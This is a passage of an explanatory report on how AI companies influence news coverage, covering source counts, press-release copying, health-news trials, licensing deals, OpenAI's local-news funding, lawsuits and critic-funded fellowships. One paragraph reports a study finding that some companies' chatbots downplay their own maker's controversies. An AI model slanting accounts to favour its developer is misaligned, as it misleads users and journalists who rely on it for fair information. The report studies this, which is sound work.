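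A few computer scientists dominated the coverage. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, a summary of the research, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, about 5% of the sample. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often than the leading Canadian experts. The most mentioned critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, and no researcher who specialised in criticising AI had more than 40.

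One journalist explained the preference for quoting people who build AI by asking who could be better to talk about it "than the one who is actually making it". Nearly 45% of the French-language coverage also ran in the business pages, where reporters are more likely to have contacts at companies than among sociologists.

The software counts people whom reporters interviewed the same as people they only mentioned. Zuckerberg, for example, can appear in an article because Facebook is in trouble. These figures therefore show who was prominent, and they don't include an industry share to compare with the 33%.

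Deciding who counts as a critic is also difficult. Dandurand and colleagues describe Bengio as an advocate of developing and deploying AI, but in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. They object that the letter's alarming vision of the future distracted from present harms such as racism and worker exploitation. But the best-known warnings from Hawking, the leading critic in their count, were also about the future. Under a different definition, Bengio would count as a critic and the shortage of critics would look less severe, at least in coverage after the letter.

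### Academics with company ties

Counting sources by affiliation treats professors as separate from industry, which is often doubtful in AI. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 follow-up by the Oxford researchers about academic sources, raises this problem in its title. Joëlle Pineau, one of the experts Canadian journalists relied on most, was a professor at McGill University while helping to lead Facebook's AI research. If an article introduces such a person only as a professor, a coder who relies on that description will classify them as an academic source.

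The Oxford figures allow a rough estimate of how much misclassifying academics with industry ties could affect the results. If half of the academics in that sample had also worked for companies, the share of sources with industry ties would have been about 41% instead of 33%. If all of them had, it would have been about 50%. In Indonesia, the same extreme assumption raises the share from 56% to 69%. Misclassification could therefore change the results considerably, but it couldn't make industry sources dominant in a sample where they were otherwise rare.

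Companies fund university research as well as employing experts, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that other researchers cite the funded papers more. Reporters tend to look for prominent experts, so they may call industry-funded researchers more often than chance would predict. Few news articles mention who paid for a professor's research, so someone coding the articles would usually have to look it up.

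Governments also have interests in AI. Dandurand and colleagues note that many Canadian AI researchers have held decision-making positions at an institute that distributes public AI funding under a national strategy to promote the technology. A scientist with no company job can therefore still have a career that depends on AI's success.

Academics with industry ties don't necessarily say what their funders want. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both had close links to the industry's rise and became prominent for their warnings about AI. A count that records only affiliation can't show whether ties matter, but a researcher could test this by comparing what academics with and without them say about the same product.

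### How old the figures are

The most cited figure, Oxford's 33%, is eight years old and predates ChatGPT by almost four years. The newest counts cover the first half of 2024, and there seem to be none for 2025 or 2026. It is therefore unclear whether industry sources still dominate now that AI coverage also deals with elections, lawsuits, jobs and electricity bills.

Some of these subjects should lower industry's share of sources. A report on a planned data centre needs quotes from residents, local officials and the electricity company, and a report on a bill in Congress needs quotes from politicians. But an article on a lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI is full of industry sources from both sides, and much of the reporting on job losses starts with a forecast from an AI executive.

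Outlets that focus on the same topic can still differ in whom they quote. In Tuasikal's sample, Kompas.com and Tempo.co both published more articles about regulating AI than about its effects on society. Government sources were as common as business sources at Tempo.co, but about a third as common as business sources at Kompas.com. This is weak evidence because Tempo.co had 23 articles, but it suggests that reporters can rely largely on business sources when they cover regulation.

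Industry's share of sources may well have fallen in AI news as a whole but stayed high in stories about launches. Researchers could test this by repeating the Oxford count on 2026 articles. They would need to report each subject separately, because a single overall percentage would mostly reflect how many launches and court hearings the sample covered.

### From sources to influence

Even a perfect count would leave open how much influence the sources had. Consider two invented reports about Northlight's Beacon 3, the office assistant from the earlier example:

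> Northlight says Beacon 3 makes mistakes in only 4% of bookkeeping tasks. Northlight's chief executive called Beacon 3 "ready for any office". The company's head of research said the test covered 10,000 invoices. An accounting professor described the result as impressive.

> Northlight says that Beacon 3 makes mistakes in only 4% of bookkeeping tasks. Its chief executive called it "ready for any office". The company's head of research admitted that the model had seen most of the test invoices in training. An accounting professor who tested it on new invoices found mistakes in 19%.

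Both reports start from the same announcement and quote two industry sources and one academic. A researcher counting sources would record them identically, but the first might encourage people to buy the product, while the second would probably discourage them. The second even relies on an industry source for its most damaging fact.

Sources and tone are correlated on average, as Vicsek and colleagues found in American newspapers. But industry sources can be common even when coverage is critical overall. Piper and Pearman found more negative than positive articles about AI in North American newspapers. Their study period included the three months in which Barakat found that 67% of sources at the New York Times were from industry.

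There is also no agreed figure for what share of sources in AI news should come from industry. Much AI news is about what companies do, and only they can answer some questions about an unreleased model. A report on GPT-6 Astra that quoted no one from OpenAI would probably be worse. To judge whether 33% or 67% is unusually high, researchers would need the same count for coverage of cars or medicines in the same newspapers, but these studies counted sources only in AI coverage.

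The argument that industry influences coverage is stronger when an article has only one source. Tuasikal found that 60% of the Indonesian articles had a single source, usually a business. Some articles with two or three sources quoted only people from companies. When all the sources are from companies, the reporter can still object, as Gizmodo did with the Astra launch, but no outsider in the article disputes the company's claims. The share of articles that rely entirely on company sources would be a more useful measure than industry's share of all sources, and no harder to calculate.

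Defenders of the inference can also reply that an executive shapes a story even when someone contradicts them. The sociologist Stuart Hall and colleagues argued in 1978 that powerful sources act as "primary definers", who define the issue so that everyone else has to respond on their terms. Barakat saw signs of this at the New York Times, which tended to call industry insiders "experts" on what AI can do but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". In the second Northlight report, too, the professor ends up discussing error rates, and nobody asks what happens to the bookkeepers. But Barakat's evidence is a selection of examples. A proper test would record who introduces each issue and whether later sources accept it.

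Source counts can also understate influence, because the people who contribute most to a story often don't appear in it. A count of the Astra coverage would include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but not the staff who chose which test results to publish or arranged the briefing. If a press officer suggests an independent professor to a reporter, the count will record an academic source.

Counts of sources leave out stories that were never written. In Columbia Journalism Review, a journalist named Haussamen said that at least some big companies look for "news deserts", places with little or no local reporting, when they choose where to build data centres. He called this a fact, but cheap land and electricity could draw companies to the same places. If he is right, the companies benefit from the lack of coverage, even though the sources in published articles may look balanced.

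## From press release to article: text comparisons, trials and interviews

Comparing an article with a company's press release shows how much of the article the company wrote, which counting the article's sources does not. It is the most direct test of whether journalists adopt what companies supply. So far, researchers have used it mostly on health and general news, and hardly at all on news about AI.

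### Measuring shared wording

A computer can compare an article with a press release by breaking the article into short, overlapping sequences of words and checking which of them also appear in the release. A 400-word article has 396 five-word sequences, since one begins at every word except the last four. If 99 of those also appear in the press release, the overlap is 25%. Five-word sequences rarely match by accident, except in names, job titles and stock phrases, while sequences of one or two words often do.

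Two articles with the same overlap can use a press release very differently. The 99 sequences might come from a single 103-word passage, such as a long quotation from the chief executive, or from a dozen sentences of about 12 words each that the reporter copied without saying so. Only the unmarked copying looks like churnalism, so it makes sense to count quotations separately.

The measure also misses paraphrase. Suppose Northlight, the invented company from earlier, announces that "Beacon 3 can do a week of bookkeeping in an hour". A reporter who writes that "the program finishes a week of bookkeeping within an hour" has repeated the whole claim, but the measured overlap is zero. In iPhone in Canada's article about GPT-6 Astra, the borrowed phrase "brings together years of research" would count as a single matching sequence.

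A reporter can also adopt a company's angle without copying a sentence, for instance by writing about the hours a product saves and not about the people who used to do the work. Text overlap doesn't show whether the reporter called a critic, and it can be high in an article that quotes an announcement at length to criticise it. High overlap is therefore good evidence that a journalist used the company's text, but low overlap is weak evidence of independence, and neither shows whether the article is favourable.

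### Publicity material in British news

*A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008), the best-known study of news and publicity material, covers British domestic news rather than AI specifically. It examines two weeks of news from 2006, with 2,207 items from five national newspapers and 402 from television and radio. For each item, the three researchers and their colleagues at Cardiff University searched for related press releases, publicity events and wire copy. They then used their own judgement, instead of automatic matching, to decide how far the item depended on that material.

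Research reported in *'Churnalism' or journalism* (Stabe, 2008) traced 19% of the newspaper items wholly or mainly to public relations material, and 49% wholly or mainly to wire services or other media. Overall, 60% of the items relied wholly or mainly on these two kinds of ready-made material, and 12% didn't use either. Only 1% of the items credited a wire service, so readers would hardly have known. According to Stabe, the research backed up Nick Davies' charge that newspapers were recycling other people's copy.

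Publicity often reached the newspapers through wire services. Of the 259 items that seemed to consist entirely of public relations material, 47% closely matched wire copy. A reporter can therefore repeat a company's words without seeing the press release, as AFP subscribers may have done with the Astra launch.

These figures probably understate the influence of publicity. Another 13% of the newspaper items looked like the result of publicity, but the researchers couldn't find the original material. Some publicity also leaves no text to compare an article with. One publicist told the researchers that he had promoted a television presenter's comeback without a general press release, by placing interviews with a few chosen outlets and giving sound bites to personal contacts.

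However, "public relations" also included police statements and announcements from charities and government departments. Businesses supplied 38% of the public relations material that the researchers identified in newspapers, more than any other group.

An article based on a press release could still be critical. The Daily Mail turned a dry government release about school nurses into a critical front-page story. When a finance company commissioned research on impatient young people to publicise its mortgages, newspapers repeated the findings fairly uncritically. BBC radio's *Today* programme used the same publicity but brought in a psychologist, who criticised the research on air.

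The researchers blamed workload for much of this. Newspapers had almost three times as many editorial pages in 2006 as in 1985, with only slightly more staff to fill them. The figures are now 20 years old, and the sample left out the business sections, where a lot of AI news appears. The 60% is therefore not a reliable estimate for coverage of OpenAI.

### Exaggeration in health news

Measuring copying, even perfectly, wouldn't show whether the copied claims were accurate. To judge accuracy, researchers need something to check the press release against, and in health news they have the scientific paper it describes.

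In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the underlying papers and with 668 resulting news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration, counting a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper. For example, a paper might report that people who drink wine have higher rates of cancer, while the press release states that wine increases the risk.

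| Exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The researchers also report these gaps as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds ratio for causal claims was 20, because the odds of an exaggerated story were about 4.3 to 1 after an exaggerated release and 0.2 to 1 after an accurate one. But exaggerated stories were about 4.5 times as common after an exaggerated release (81% compared with 18%), not 20 times.

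Most of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases, which scientists normally approve, so reporters deserve less blame for hype than they usually get. The finding also suggests that journalists pass on the strength of a claim as well as its subject. This matters for AI because launch announcements contain many strong claims.

Exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more coverage. For all three kinds of exaggeration, the share of releases that made the news was about seven percentage points higher among the exaggerated ones (59% compared with 52% for advice, for instance), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Sumner and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of a benefit, although their sample was too small to rule one out. For advice, the plausible range ran from a loss of six points to a gain of 21.

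A bigger limitation, which Sumner and colleagues acknowledge, is that the study can't show that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A press officer and a reporter might both overstate a paper about chocolate and memory in the same way, even if the reporter had never read the release.

### A trial that changed the press releases

Several of the same researchers dealt with this problem by running an experiment. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) got nine British press offices to send them health press releases just before publication. They assigned 312 releases at random to four groups:

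- In one group, they suggested changes that would match the headline and main claims to the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for a correlation.
- In another, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect.
- In a third, they suggested both changes.
- In the control group, they suggested an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

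The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. The researchers then collected 2,257 news stories, and the people who coded them didn't know which group each release had been in.

A trial like this can show cause because it uses random assignment. Tempting studies about chocolate and dull ones about enzymes are spread roughly equally across the groups, as are careful and careless press officers. If news coverage then differs between the groups by more than chance would produce, the suggested changes must be the reason. Sumner and colleagues could not assume that exaggerated releases were otherwise similar to the rest, because university staff had chosen which ones to exaggerate.

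Adams and colleagues compared the groups as they had randomly assigned them. They also compared releases by what they contained when they went out, but this second comparison loses the benefit of randomisation.

| Outcome in the news | With and without the suggested change | With and without the feature in the final release |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
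| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

Of the randomised differences, only the one for headlines was statistically significant, and it came from the group with both changes, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence. In the group where the researchers suggested only more accurate claims, 49% did, a slightly lower share than in the control group.

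The differences between the randomised groups were small partly because their press releases ended up similar. Press offices rejected many of the suggested changes, and many offices had become more cautious without them. The main claims matched the evidence in 82% of the releases that received no suggestions about those claims, compared with 91% of those that did. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that causal overstatements had declined since the 2014 study came out.

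News stories were 28 percentage points more likely to make an accurate main claim when the press release did (67% compared with 39%). The suggestions changed only about nine releases in 100. If the wording of the release caused the entire gap, they should have raised the share of accurate stories by about 2.5 points (28 × 0.09). The trial found an increase of two points. This is what one would expect if press releases strongly affected the news, but it is too small to distinguish from no effect.

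The trial's result on news coverage was clearer. Releases with the suggested corrections to their claims were as likely to get coverage as those without (55% in both cases), so press officers probably won't lose coverage by adding "may" to a headline.

An AI developer could run the same trial by stating in a randomly chosen half of its announcements that nobody outside the company had checked the test results. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the result is hard to predict. Reporters may trust a university more than a company describing its own product, which would make them less likely to repeat the company's claims. But health reporters can read the scientific paper, while reporters covering a model launch often have only the company's own figures that day.

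### AI news and research press releases

No published study seems to match a sample of AI developers' announcements with the articles about them. The closest, *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares whole channels. It uses 21,773 English-language texts and videos about using language models in health, from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. These include 2,254 American news articles, 634 press releases about research, and material from YouTube, TikTok and Reddit.

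News was the least positive of the five channels. Its tone was neutral on average, while press releases were positive on average and TikTok and YouTube were the most enthusiastic. News articles also raised more problems. For example, 79% mentioned risks to the quality of information, such as made-up answers, compared with 57% of press releases. 32% of news articles put the subject in a broader social or political context, compared with 13% of press releases.

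This counts somewhat against the idea that journalists simply copy what they receive, but the evidence is weak because the researchers didn't link any article to a particular release. If reporters had copied each of the 634 releases once, word for word, the copies would have made up only 28% of the news sample, and critical articles on other subjects could easily have outweighed them. The news articles were somewhat longer, which left more room to mention a risk. The risks were also coded by a language model with only moderate accuracy (an F1 score of 74 out of 100).

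The press releases came from universities, medical centres and similar organisations, not from companies like OpenAI. A hospital announcing a study of ChatGPT has less reason to praise the product than the company that sells it. However, fewer than 3% of the releases explained how a language model produces its answers, and the same was true of the news articles. Journalists may have left this out because the releases did, but it is just as likely that both groups thought it too technical.

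A proper study of AI news would start with every announcement that several developers made over a year. Leaving out the announcements that nobody covered would overstate how often journalists use company material. The researchers would then collect the coverage from the following weeks, measure how much text it shares with the announcements, excluding quotations, and record what each reporter added, such as an outside test or a critic's objection. Tracing wire copy separately would also help. Exaggeration would be the hardest thing to judge, because there is often no independent paper to compare an AI announcement with.

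### What reporters say about access and time

Comparing texts can't explain why reporters use company material, so some researchers have asked them. Fermiano and Goerg (2025) surveyed 90 journalists from 32 countries in 2024 for *From Hype to Reality*, a report for the journalism nonprofit Pulitzer Center. Of these journalists, 31% said their main sources of information on AI included the technology industry's public relations, and 32% named technology companies' posts on social media. Some probably chose both, so between 32% and 63% chose at least one.

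More of the journalists relied on other journalists' work, with 63% naming news sites. This resembles the Cardiff finding on wire copy, since the articles that reporters read for background may already contain company material. Academic journals were named by 49%, which suggests that reporters don't rely only on companies.

The journalists had volunteered for the survey, and only half of them had ever written about AI. The barriers to in-depth reporting they chose most often were a lack of training (53%) and a poor understanding of basic concepts (51%). A third chose difficulty getting data or sources. The survey didn't list pressure from companies among the barriers, so it can't show how common that pressure is.

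Fermiano and Goerg also interviewed 12 experts, who were harsher. One said that journalists "just echo what someone says". Another complained that when a legal scholar gives a talk about AI, the reporters are all at a company's conference. Most of the experts were sceptical or critical of AI, and few worked as journalists, so their comments are better evidence of how critics see the press than of what happens in newsrooms.

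Reporters often mention limits on time and space. One Canadian journalist interviewed by Dandurand and colleagues said there was "only room for so much depth about technical issues". In *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) argue that established media have kept AI a "cold" controversy, with little of the conflict found in research and policy debates. Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* quotes an expert named Porto, who blames the economics of news for giving audiences "more of what's new and less of what's nuanced". If this is right, company material gets into the news without anyone having to apply pressure, mainly because it saves time, as Gandy's theory of information subsidies predicts.

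Steven Levy, who writes for Wired and has covered technology for more than 40 years, discussed reporters' access to technology companies in a May 2025 interview with the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). He recalled visiting Microsoft in 1984 with no press officer in the room. Now even the head of a four-person startup may have a public relations firm that wants to sit in. For a profile of Anthropic, Levy attended company meetings and interviewed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, several times. He promises companies a fair hearing in return for such access, but also talks to their critics.

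Levy rejects the idea that press officers create the enthusiasm. He thinks AI isn't overhyped and that anyone can see how remarkable the models are by using them. If he is right, some favourable coverage reflects reporters' own experience of the products rather than the companies' publicity.

Companies can still influence coverage by choosing which journalists get access. Levy thinks a reputation for telling fair stories helped him get into Anthropic. He also said Meta's Mark Zuckerberg now prefers podcasters who won't press him on a tough issue. A reporter for 404 Media says press offices have very different strategies for which journalists they deal with and how. If a company gives its interviews to sympathetic reporters, the published interviews will be friendlier on average, even if every reporter writes exactly what they think.

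Founders can get friendly interviews without carefully choosing who interviews them. In WNYC Studios' *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, the former technology reporter Sam Harnett criticised interviewers who cast founders as heroes overcoming adversity. The programme played a 2018 interview with the head of the ride-hailing company Lyft as an example. This habit may have carried over to AI, but a few clips can't show how common it is.

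Research on these exchanges mostly leaves out the press officers. *A Matter of Mindset?*, a 2024 study of corporate newsrooms, draws on interviews with ten people who run communications at large Swiss organisations in fields like insurance and public transport, and three people from news organisations, about how they used AI in their own work. There seem to be no comparable interviews with press officers at AI developers, who could explain how they choose reporters for a briefing or what they do when someone breaks an embargo. There is also no systematic survey of AI reporters about threats to withdraw access. The evidence on pressure therefore consists of individual accounts, which reporters who depend on a company for access have a reason not to give.

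### Press releases written with AI

Many companies now use language models to help write their press releases. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimated that by the end of this period, language models had written or substantially changed about 24% of the text on the distribution service Newswire and 16% on PRNewswire.

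The method estimates the share of machine-written text in a large collection, without deciding whether a machine wrote any particular text. It gave estimates of 2% to 3% even for releases from before ChatGPT, so the true figures may be slightly lower. The estimates stopped rising at the end of 2023, but Liang and colleagues point out that newer models may be harder to detect. The data are more than two years old, so the share today could be much higher. They cover press releases from companies of every kind, and AI developers often announce products on their own websites instead.

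Press releases already saved journalists work, and machine writing now makes them easy for companies to produce as well. This doesn't by itself give companies more influence over the news, because a release is still the company's version of events and journalists can still check or ignore it. But a press officer could send 50 outlets 50 differently worded versions of an announcement, each suited to that outlet's readers. The resulting articles might share hardly any five-word sequences, even though they were all based on one company's material.

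Journalists can also reduce the overlap between an article and a press release by having a language model rewrite the release. *Developing Story*, a 2024 study of generative AI in journalism, examined the chatbot conversations of journalists at two news agencies. Press releases made up 30 of the 137 pieces of source material that the researchers identified in the journalists' requests at one agency, and four of 45 at the other. The resulting article may contain only the company's claims and still have little wording in common with the release. Future studies will probably have to match claims instead of words, which is slower and requires more judgement.

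A chatbot could also change how an article treats the chatbot's maker. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested 21 models from seven AI companies by asking them to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Models from some companies, but not all, tended to downplay their own maker's controversies. The study tested answers to open-ended questions rather than drafts of news articles, and an editor might notice the softer treatment. But a reporter who used one of the biased models to write about its maker could end up with a gentler article without hearing from the company's press office.

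## Payments, licensing deals and lawsuits between AI companies and newsrooms

Many news organisations take money from the AI developers they report on. Others are suing those developers, and a few do both. Romero (2025) asked in *The OpenAI-American Media Merger Is Now Complete* whether the mainstream media can cover OpenAI without bias in these circumstances. These ties are well documented, because companies announce many of them and courts publish the filings. There is much less evidence on whether they change what journalists write.

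### What the licensing deals contain

Under a licensing deal, an AI developer pays a publisher to use its content. OpenAI signed its first with the Associated Press (AP) in July 2023, for part of AP's text archive. *OpenAI strikes deal with Associated Press to license archive of news stories* (2023), AP's own report published by Fortune, describes the agreement. The German group Axel Springer, which owns Politico, signed that December. The Financial Times, News Corp, The Atlantic and Vox Media followed in spring 2024.

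By late 2025, nearly twenty media groups had deals with OpenAI, according to CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) counts 91 confirmed deals between news publishers and AI companies.

Most of the contracts are secret, so the known sums come mainly from reporters' sources. The trade publication Press Gazette keeps a running list, and *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) collects reported terms.

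| Date | Deal | Reported payment | What the developer can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AP and OpenAI | Not public | Part of the text archive |
| May 2024 | Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI | At least $16 million a year | Magazine and web archives |
| May 2024 | News Corp and OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits | Current and archived articles |
| May 2025 | New York Times and Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Summaries, excerpts and training |
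| March 2026 | News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archived and new articles |

Developers want older articles to train their models on, and permission to summarise new ones when users ask about the news. Some deals, such as Le Monde's contract with the AI search company Perplexity, cover only the summaries. Besides money, publishers often get credits for the developer's software and links to their sites from its chatbot. Le Monde was the first to share revenue from these deals with its journalists, who get 25% of it and so have a small personal stake in the deals.

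The sums are modest for large publishers. OpenAI pays News Corp about $50 million a year, while News Corp's annual revenue is roughly $10 billion. The magazine publisher Future called its deal "not financially material". But the deals are more attractive than their share of revenue suggests, because the articles already exist, so most of the payment is profit.

Developers may also be paying publishers not to sue. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis, quoted by The Decoder, called OpenAI's payments essentially hush money and "pure lobbying" to prevent more copyright lawsuits. News Corp's history partly fits this. In September 2023 its chief executive said the company was "much more interested in negotiation" than in litigation, according to CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024), and eight months later it signed with OpenAI. If Jarvis is right, OpenAI could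 get what it paid for even if the publisher's coverage stayed hostile.

### OpenAI's funding for local news

OpenAI also pays for new newsrooms. In January 2025 it agreed to fund Axios Local newsletters in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville for three years, and in 2026 the companies added nine more. According to CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026), OpenAI covers the start-up costs, including staff, and gives Axios employees free use of its tools. In return, OpenAI can train its models on Axios' free articles. The companies won't disclose how much OpenAI pays or whether the contract prevents Axios from suing OpenAI.

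Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, explained OpenAI's interest by saying, "They need some wins." OpenAI also has a practical interest, because its American users write about a million prompts a week looking for local news, and ChatGPT can only summarise news that someone has reported.

The contract doesn't guarantee editorial independence. VandeHei told CJR it was "silent" on the subject because both sides took that independence for granted. An explicit clause would be safer, since editors could point to it if OpenAI complained about a story. Axios does state its independence in some articles about AI companies' deals with the media, such as *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. But CJR reported that Axios doesn't mention the deal in most of its other coverage of OpenAI. The omission matters because OpenAI gives Axios valuable access, including the interview with Altman the day before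 the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

Axios has kept reporting on ChatGPT's alleged role in teenage suicides, and has covered fights over data centres in cities where OpenAI helped fund its local reporting. VandeHei is also enthusiastic about AI himself and has said that anyone who thinks it is overhyped is "on drugs or just not using it correctly". If Axios turned out to be friendlier to OpenAI than other outlets are, his opinions could explain both the coverage and the deal.

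OpenAI probably has the most leverage over Axios when their contract comes up for renewal. VandeHei told Nieman Lab (2025) that Axios planned to keep the first four newsrooms if OpenAI's funding stopped, but Axios Local was still not profitable in August 2026.

Other grants go through intermediaries. In 2023, OpenAI gave the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms, $5 million in cash and up to $5 million in credits. The project passed money from this grant on to 31 newsrooms, and the first 13 received between $25,000 and $200,000 each. In July 2026, OpenAI promised the project another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years. OpenAI and Microsoft also gave $10 million to the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, initially so that five newsrooms could each hire someone to work on AI projects for two years.

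When OpenAI funds newsrooms through an intermediary, it is harder for the company to punish one for a critical story, but also harder for readers to find out about the money. The City, a New York outlet, received one of the first 13 grants. CJR pointed out that The City didn't mention the grant in an article that used ChatGPT to map which neighbourhoods the outlet covered. All these arrangements at least leave the publisher in charge of its newsroom, unlike OpenAI's purchase of the talk show TBPN.

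### Lawsuits and lost readers

Publishers that sue AI developers have a motive to cover them more harshly. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, arguing that they had copied its articles to build products that compete with it. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a rule in American law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copier transformed the work into something new and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

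In March 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed but dismissed some others, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025). A month later Ziff Davis, which owns the technology sites CNET and PCMag, filed a similar suit against OpenAI. The court has since dismissed parts of that case too.

In September 2026, both sides in the Times case asked Stein to decide the central questions without a jury. PPC Land reported that five news organisations counted 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs. The counts are compatible because OpenAI's covers only what the models produced, not the articles that went into them. Axios reported in *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) that the US Justice Department backed OpenAI and that a trial could begin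 in 2027. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that Stein had not ruled by the start of November.

Nine regional newspapers that sued OpenAI and Microsoft in November 2025 want more than $10 billion in damages, much more than any known licensing deal is worth.

Publishers that haven't sued may have a grievance too, because AI summaries answer questions that used to bring readers to their sites. Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) cites an estimate by TollBit that AI search tools send publishers 95.7% fewer visits than ordinary Google search. TollBit runs a marketplace where AI firms pay publishers, so it has an interest in the result. Penske, the owner of Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in September 2025 over the AI summaries in its search results. Penske blames lost traffic for a fall of more than a third in its income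 from shopping links since the end of 2024.

OpenAI accuses the New York Times of letting its lawsuit against the company affect its journalism. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI complains that the newspaper hardly covered two June 2025 rulings that favoured other AI developers, and that it puts reminders of its lawsuit in the middle of stories about OpenAI.

The second complaint is weak, since readers need such a reminder to judge the story. The first may have some merit, but OpenAI offers no count of articles. It names five outlets that reported the rulings more fully, and two of them, the Wall Street Journal and the Guardian, belong to publishers with OpenAI deals. Those deals could just as easily have made the two papers more attentive to good news for AI developers.

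### Reporters whose pay comes from AI's critics

Some supporters of the industry suspect that its critics are buying influence over the news. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, launched in 2022, pays journalists, mostly early in their careers, to spend several months at newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and NBC News. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which warns about those risks, is also a donor.

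In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of those nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, helped to fund the reporter's salary. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published by Semafor, reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about this funding, not about the reporting. NBC then quietly added a note about the connection. OpenAI had a point, because readers should have known about the funding from the start.

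Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from its fellows' work, and that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and the owner of The Verge told Tani that fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

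But a firewall protects only the decisions made after a fellow arrives, when Tarbell has already chosen the person and the subject. A newsroom that couldn't afford another AI reporter gets one, and if the selectors preferred candidates who worry about AI, coverage could become more critical without anyone giving instructions. Tarbell says it looks for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". That standard is reasonable, but people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about who understands it.

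Tani credits the fellows with scoops, including stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and some positive stories about AI. Tani still advises editors to think twice about taking on journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view. Semafor itself briefly had a Tarbell fellow, whose work it never published, and in 2024 it was one of several news organisations to announce a partnership with Microsoft.

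The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 Tarbell fellows' published work and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. The review had no comparison group, and other AI reporters may write about these topics just as often. Several of the subjects it lists, such as deepfakes and the energy use of data centres, worry many people with no connection to Tarbell's donors. The Examiner also has financial ties to the industry, since Press Gazette lists it among the publishers that made AI deals with Meta and Google in December 2025.

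The Examiner makes a better argument about staffing. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow about a month before it announced major layoffs. When a newsroom is shrinking, outside money can determine which reporting survives, even if the donor never reads a draft. OpenAI's money for Axios can have the same effect, although it mostly pays for local news.

Critics of AI companies provide much less money. Tarbell reports receiving between $100,000 and $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, and its programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. But Tarbell pays people to write about AI, while publishers put most licensing revenue into their general accounts. A dollar from Tarbell therefore probably affects AI coverage more than a dollar from a licensing deal.

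### Evidence that money changes coverage

Records of payments show an opportunity and a motive for influence, but they seldom show that the payments affected coverage. The clearest change to any of the articles described here is the note that NBC added after a complaint, not a payment.

Some editors have publicly criticised their own employers' deals. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* reports that Damon Beres, The Atlantic's technology editor, called the magazine's agreement with OpenAI a "devil's bargain" after it was signed. Bryan Walsh, an editorial director at Vox, compared Vox Media's deal to the news industry's earlier misplaced hopes in Facebook and online video. The deals therefore didn't silence criticism when they were new. But suppressing it then would have been especially embarrassing, whereas nobody outside would notice if an editor decided a year later not to assign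 a story about ChatGPT's mistakes.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that many of the sites that stopped blocking AI companies' data-gathering software belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. There seems to be no published study of whether outlets with such deals cover AI differently from outlets without them.

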